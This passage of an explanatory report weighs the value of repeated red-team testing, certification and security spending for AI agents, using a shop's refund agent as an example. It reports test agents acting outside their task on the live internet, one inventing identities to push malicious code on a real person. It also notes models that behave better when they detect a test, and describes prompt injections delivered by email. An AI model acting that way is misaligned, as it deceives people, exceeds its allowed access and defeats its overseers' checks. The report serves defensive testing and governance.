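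These calculations assume that any attacker would succeed 0.05% of the time, but that rate was measured against GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. An attacker using different methods might succeed more often. For one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. If it were 9%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.05% also covers only "direct" injections. A stranger's email to the shop seems closer to an indirect injection, which reaches a model through material such as web pages. For indirect injections, OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several benchmarks, so the failure rate could be many times higher than 0.05%.

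The training still makes sense, because the model is probably much harder to attack than its predecessors and OpenAI could not have produced so many attacks by hand. But measuring the improvement fairly would require an attacker that was not used in the training.

### Outside checks that repeat

That loop involved only people who worked for OpenAI and systems it had built. Outsiders can also repeat their own checks, although a participant in one of the workshops Rao and colleagues describe complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off.

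Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of leading AI companies time each check according to how fast its subject changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as configuration settings. Each certificate would state the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until an auditor had done another review.

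This would suit the shop well. It can't inspect its provider's model, but it could buy from a provider whose certificate lapses when the model changes materially, and retest when that happens. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system must be to require new certification. If every update counts, certificates will be suspended for much of the year and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. A threshold that only large updates meet may fail to trigger new certification for one like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

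Bug bounties can run all year and bring in people who attack in very different ways. However, the organiser doesn't control how hard anyone tries, which weakens the results as evidence. Anthropic counted the attempts in its public bounty before the Fable 5 launch, so readers knew how much effort lay behind the two successes. If the shop opened a bounty and received no reports for six months, the agent might be secure, or the prize might not have attracted anyone. Giving participants test accounts would let the shop count their attempts and tell the difference.

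Certification with recurring tests already exists for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires outside testing for several kinds of failure at least every three months and a full audit every year. By comparison, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for independent assessments at least once a year. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, was among the first companies to obtain the AIUC-1 certificate and describes quarterly attacks across more than a thousand risk scenarios.

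AIUC-1 examines a particular agent as well as the management around it, which is all an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the seller chooses the auditor and decides which agent and tools the certificate covers. The shop could certify the agent it had in January and leave out the vouchers it added in May. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly test results.

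AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would have to pay for losses caused by agents they had certified. This is a real incentive that most auditors lack, but it will be weak for failures that cost AIUC little, such as a leak of addresses that nobody traces to the agent.

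Another concern is AIUC's independence. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), AIUC's team helps the customer close any gaps and then tests the result, before a separate firm carries out the audit. Schellman is one such firm and presents itself as an assessor only. Its chief executive, Desai, has warned about auditors who judge controls they helped to design. The separate audit reduces this problem, but the auditor still depends on AIUC for the attack results.

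### What can go wrong with repeated tests

Repeated tests can all miss the same thing, as the teams that attacked Fable 5 before its launch all missed the request to fix code. Automation can make this worse. OpenAI noted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, an earlier account of its methods, that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's results suggest that this has improved a good deal.

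The usual remedy is to vary the tests. Microsoft recommends adding new attacks to every round, and Brundage and colleagues want loosely structured red teaming to continue alongside standard tests because it finds failures that nobody thought to list. The shop can change its outside testers every year and tell them only the goal. Variety makes a shared blind spot less likely, but testers still can't rule out an attack that none of them has imagined.

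Systems can also become fitted to the test. A programmer who sees the results of the same 50 attacks every night will get good at stopping those 50. The shop can hide a fifth of its stored attacks from the programmers and compare how often the hidden and visible attacks succeed. If the hidden ones succeed more often, the ordinary score overstates the system's security. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to train on an auditor's tests without permission, and that auditors put distinctive markers in the test material so they can later check whether a model has learned it. Neither measure helps if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better. Rao and colleagues list this among the reasons to observe systems in real use in addition to testing them.

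A third danger is that nobody reads the results. An AI judge as accurate as the one Lempinen and colleagues used would still raise about four false alarms a night on the 50 stored attacks. By March, the person who receives them will probably have stopped opening them. Counting payments instead of using a judge would avoid most of these alarms. NIST's older framework for computer systems, the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, includes analysing and responding to the output as part of monitoring. Srivastava, who writes that "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal", would also alert senior management whenever reviewers have more signals than they can handle.

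Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking tests from July 2026 in which agents took 19 actions outside their task on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into public software, but the person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

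The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and its security team noticed only when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A test environment can therefore go out of date, as a control can, and routine makes this easier to overlook. The shop's nightly attacks are harmless only while the copy stays separate from the real system. If somebody later connects the copy to the live mail server, the shop may start sending malicious emails to its own customers. Stricter separation lowers that risk but makes the test less realistic, so the shop has to accept some risk and some loss of realism.

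### From a series of tests to a claim about a period

A series of tests helps the shop with the insurer's question mainly because it shortens the time for which a broken control can go unnoticed. Suppose the time between tests is *T*, and each test has a probability *d* of finding a given failure. A control that breaks at a random moment will, on average, wait *T*/2 for the next test. If that test misses the failure, the shop waits another *T* for the one after, and so on. The average time until discovery is

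*T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

| Time between tests | Every test finds the failure | Four in five do | One in two does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

A mediocre test every month finds failures as quickly, on average, as a perfect one every quarter, but only if each test has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If every test misses the same kind of failure, the chance of detecting it, *d*, is zero, and it stays hidden however often the shop tests. The shop can estimate *d* by planting failures. For example, it might switch off the filter for account names on a test copy without telling anyone and see whether the testers notice.

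Repeated clean results also support stronger claims about the average success rate, but not about the rate in any one month. If the shop sends 300 attack emails each month for a year and none of the 3,600 succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the average success rate for emails like those was below about 0.08% across the twelve test days. For May alone, it has only 300 attempts, so the rate that month could have been close to 1%.

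The days between tests are harder to cover. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for a few days in late April 2025, so a company that tested on the first of every month would have had normal results before and after it. Testing after each change covers some of these days, if the company learns of the change. Logs also help. If the payment software records every change to the refund limit, the shop can show that the limit was £100 on every day without a test. There is no such record of how easily a stranger could have fooled the agent on an untested day such as 14 August.

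By December, the shop could give the insurer a list of every change since February, the tests that followed each one, the failures they found and the number of days each repair took. Three failures on that list would be evidence that the tests could find problems, which a year of perfect scores would not provide, though they might worry the insurer at first. If one of the failures had existed for six weeks before a test caught it, the shop would have to check the refunds from those weeks and couldn't claim that the control had worked all year.

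## What the spending buys

The list the shop could show its insurer would be expensive to produce, because the shop would have to pay testers and programmers, and managers would have to keep the register up to date. Whether this was worth the money depends on the losses it prevented, which are much harder to count than the costs.

### What organisations pay for

Companies seem to have adopted governance faster than testing. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), published in August by the research firm IANS with Artico Search, reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). Of their organisations, 66% had a separate AI policy and 61% were aligning with NIST's AI framework, but only 16% used AI-specific red teaming. About 71% had not yet tested their AI systems adversarially, and 37% said it wasn't a priority. The sample is small, and 16%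 of it is only about 18 people, but the gap between 61% and 16% is too wide to be chance.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (January 2026) is more encouraging. It found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% did so periodically and 24% only once, while about a third had no process. But the question covered any security assessment before deployment, so a company that only sends its suppliers a yearly questionnaire could presumably count itself among the 40%.

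Companies that sell testing also publish surveys, and have an interest in the results. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026. Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* reports that 66% said most of their AI systems underwent formal security testing. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reports, from the same research, that 89% of organisations lacked "comprehensive" testing. Both figures can be true, but the second gives organisations more reason to buy testing. According to Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*, Applause, another testing company, found that about a third of organisations used rigorous methods such as red teaming.

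THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the security vendor Kiteworks, which found that 6% of education organisations had red teamed their AI. Kiteworks surveyed 225 people across ten industries, so the 6% may represent one or two respondents.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors a yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the study's last two editions. The share of organisations using adversarial testing rose from 22% to 25%, while the other five AI governance controls measured in both years became less common. Only 19% reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI. The study draws a different sample each year, so a three-point change may reflect only the difference in samples.

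AI testing also has to compete with other security work for money. Pentera, which sells security testing, surveyed 300 US security leaders for its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). It found that 78% of their companies funded AI security from the existing security budget, and only 1% had a separate budget for it.

### When a test is worth paying for

A test is worth paying for only if the result could change what somebody does. Schneier's *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* accepts two reasons for buying a penetration test: the company will fix the flaws the testers find, or someone needs a frightening report to persuade the boss to spend more. Anyone with neither reason would be paying to learn what Schneier says for free, "You're vulnerable." An unused report can also do harm, because a lawyer may later ask why the company paid to document its weaknesses and then didn't fix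 them.

Suppose automatic refunds would save the shop £20,000 a year in staff time, but there is a 20% chance that the agent has a flaw that would cost £60,000. Launching without a test has an expected gain of £20,000 − 0.2 × £60,000, or £8,000, so the shop would launch. With a perfect test, it would launch only if the agent had no flaw, for an expected gain of 0.8 × £20,000, or £16,000. The test is therefore worth up to £8,000. If a £5,000 repair would remove the flaw, the test is worth £11,000, because the shop could then launch either way.

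Real tests are worth less. Without the repair option, a test that finds the flaw half the time is worth £4,000. If it also raises a false alarm about one sound agent in ten, the shop loses some good launches and the value falls to £2,400. The test is worth nothing to this decision, however many flaws it finds, if the finance director would launch regardless of the results.

The result also has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones, as Kaur argues. If a team can break every agent on the market, its report may help the programmers, but the director can't use it to judge whether this agent is better or worse than the rest.

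Governance spending can make tests more valuable because, as *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out, somebody still has to decide whether the risk in a red-team report is acceptable. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, one in eight of whom said their organisation hadn't established who was accountable for AI security. These respondents were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. However, the group is small, and general disorganisation may explain both the unclear accountability and the missing controls.

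Sometimes the spending changes a customer's decision. Forrester advises security teams to tie red teaming to revenue, since customers want safety reports. Companies may invest in paperwork that does little for security, partly because a report can pay for itself by winning a contract.

### How much is enough?

The best-known answer comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A company has some information to protect. Without further spending, the probability of a breach is *v*, and a breach would cost *L*. If the company spends *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The expected net benefit is

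(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

A company should keep spending on security until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives an example in which a breach would cost $100 million and has a 20% probability, so the expected loss is $20 million. Spending *z* million dollars reduces the probability to 0.2/(1 + *z*). The first million halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The company stops after the fourth million, which saves only $1 million.

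The example assumes that early spending works much better for a database of the same value with an 80% probability of a breach. The first million saves $70 million, but the fourth saves only about $600,000, so the company stops at $3 million. The more vulnerable database therefore gets less money.

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of *S*, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The best amount can be lower than this ceiling, and the company in the example spends 20%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the ceiling doesn't hold for every *S*.

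The model fits AI poorly because it treats vulnerability as fixed. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) notes that the model covers a single asset, a single period and a one-time investment, and ignores information about attacks. If nothing changed after January, the shop would have little reason to buy a second test. Extensions such as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) try to add a time dimension.

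Attackers also respond to what defenders do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that following the original model often leads to too little spending. A defender may sensibly spend up to the entire potential loss, and a small change in vulnerability can move the best amount from that maximum to zero. That seems closer to the shop's position, where one published attack could quickly change the risk.

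The model's rule about the next dollar is still useful, and it applies to tests as well as to controls.

### What three extra tests are worth

Suppose a large retailer runs an email filter that has a 7.85% chance of breaking each month, the illustrative rate used earlier. Each month that ends with the filter broken costs the retailer $100,000. A test at the end of every year finds any break and the retailer repairs it, so each year starts with a working filter.

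With only that yearly test, the filter works at an average of 61% of month-ends, and the retailer loses about $466,000 a year. If the retailer tests every quarter, finds every break each time and repairs it immediately, the filter works at an average of 85% of month-ends. The three extra tests reduce losses by about $287,000 a year, so together they save money if they cost less than about $96,000 each.

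That average hides how quickly the returns fall:

| Extra tests a year, evenly spaced | Month-ends with a working filter | Yearly saving | Added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | $176,000 | $176,000 |
| 2 | 82% | $249,000 | $72,000 |
| 3 | 85% | $287,000 | $39,000 |
| 11 (monthly testing) | 92% | $372,000 | $85,000, or about $11,000 for each of eight tests |

If a test costs $90,000, buying one is the best choice, though buying three is still better than buying none. Forrester's 2025 prices for AI red teaming ranged from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full system. Even one extra test would lose money at $200,000, while all three would be worth the price at $25,000, though monthly testing would not.

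A $25,000 test probably won't find everything. If each extra test catches half of the existing breaks, the filter works at 76% of month-ends and the three tests save about $178,000, so they pay for themselves if each costs less than about $59,000. The saving falls by less than half because a June test can catch breaks that the March test missed. If the tests always miss the same half of possible breaks, the saving is about $124,000, or $41,000 per test.

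The result is the same $178,000 if the tests find every break but the retailer repairs only half of them each time. A manager who got all of them repaired at once would be worth about $109,000 a year to the retailer, with no additional tests. This is the best financial case for governance in the example, but certification alone would provide none of that value.

These results scale with the $100,000 figure, which is invented, and they leave out the cost of repairs. A company that doesn't know what a broken month costs can't tell whether it is testing too much or too little.

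### Where to spend the next dollar

Besides running more tests, the retailer could buy better ones, repair breaks faster, or give its agent less power. To compare these options, suppose it already tests quarterly, each test finds half of the breaks, and repairs take two months. By the formula in the previous section, a break then lasts an average of 4.5 months before a test finds it, and 6.5 months including the repair.

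| What the retailer buys | Months until discovery | Months to repair | Average cost of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4.5 | 2 | $650,000 |
| Deeper exercises that find four breaks in five | 2.25 | 2 | $425,000 |
| Monthly tests of the same quality | 1.5 | 2 | $350,000 |
| Repairs within two weeks | 4.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| Fewer permissions, which halve the monthly loss | 4.5 | 2 | $325,000 |

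The order depends on where the retailer starts. If it already tested monthly, testing twice as often would shorten a break by about three weeks, while the faster repairs would shorten it by six. The retailer also has to compare prices, since the cheapest improvement may be the best buy even if it saves less time.

A deeper exercise can also make later tests cheaper, a benefit the table leaves out. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company turns human testers' findings into evaluations it can rerun quickly and cheaply. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts using the red teamers' prompts as seeds. The retailer might pay for one thorough exercise and then replay its attacks every month, although the replays won't find new kinds of failure.

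The evidence for faster repair comes mostly from IBM's study. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for longer ones. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes almost all of the difference to speed. But size and complexity probably make a breach slower to contain as well as more expensive, so faster repair might save less than the gap suggests.

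Reducing permissions looks like the best place to start. IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of the organisations in its study had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), both in the systems around the model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of those with AI breaches lacked proper access controls on their AI. That figure is less striking given that only 40% of the whole sample reported using such controls.

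*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to grow. When governance lags behind capability, companies give more capable systems more authority, and the cost of securing them can rise faster than the gain in productivity. If the shop stopped its agent from changing delivery addresses, it would close that route to every attacker, including those its testers can't imitate. Staff would then have to change the addresses themselves, at a cost the shop can measure.

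### How good is the evidence?

There is no direct evidence that testing AI systems reduces losses. To get it, researchers could choose companies at random, pay for their testing and compare their losses with those of other companies over several years.

Research on ordinary cybersecurity is the nearest substitute. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of how security measures relate to real incidents. Reducing the number of ways into a system had the strongest link to fewer incidents, followed by installing security updates quickly. How well a company implemented a control seemed to matter more than whether it had the control. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and red teaming doesn't appear in the ranking. Researchers also tend to study what they can see from outside a company, which favours some controls over others.

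Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, one of the review's main sources, shows how fragile such rankings can be. It compared insurance claims with customers' answers to a questionnaire. Companies without automated "hardening", which enforces secure settings, were 5.58 times as likely to have an incident as companies with it. But 96% of companies had it, so the comparison rests on the unusual 4% that didn't. Companies that required a second proof of identity for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, but it is hard to believe that the requirement caused the difference. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple correlations like these can be spurious.

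In HackerOne's survey, organisations that tested at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related incident, but they may also have been more careful in other ways. Stephens reports that attacks and costs rose with the number of AI systems, even as companies used more testing methods. This doesn't show that testing fails, because companies with the most AI systems have the most targets for attackers and the most reason to test.

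IBM's list of factors associated with cheaper breaches includes offensive security testing, according to the security vendor Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means*. However, every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether testing prevents breaches.

Preparing for incidents has similar support. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that organisations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal can't stop an attacker from getting in, so at least part of the difference is probably because organisations that rehearse are better run. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had not rehearsed their response to an AI incident.

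There is still good reason to expect testing to help, since a thief can't use a flaw that the shop has already found and repaired. But nobody knows how much a typical test saves, so any precise figure for the return on AI red teaming depends on assumptions like the $100,000 above.

### When one test is enough

A museum uses a language model to draft captions, and a curator edits each one before printing it. The model has no tools and no access to visitors' data. If a broken safeguard would cost the museum $1,000 a month, one extra test a year would save it about $1,800 at the retailer's decay rate. At Forrester's lowest price of $25,000, that test pays for itself only if a broken safeguard would cost more than about $14,000 a month. The museum should test once before it starts using the model, perhaps with a free tool, and spend the rest of its money elsewhere.

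Proportionate testing makes sense for dangerous systems too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relays a recommendation to start with cheap benchmarks and pay for in-depth red teaming only if a model's score suggests it could do serious harm. The saving depends on whether the benchmark can identify the models that need further testing.

A small budget can also justify a single test if more testing would leave no money to fix the flaws it finds. A company with $50,000 would usually do better to buy one $25,000 test and spend the rest on repairs than to buy two tests. A repair may help for years if it is a fixed rule, such as a payment cap.

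Frequent outside testing is harder to justify for the refund agent. If a broken month costs the shop £4,000, about the loss from forty successful emails, one extra outside exercise is worth roughly £7,000, and later ones are worth less. Those savings alone probably wouldn't cover the cost of professional red teamers every quarter. The shop could have its own staff run most of the attacks and hire outsiders only for large changes, although the risk of leaking customers' addresses may justify spending more.
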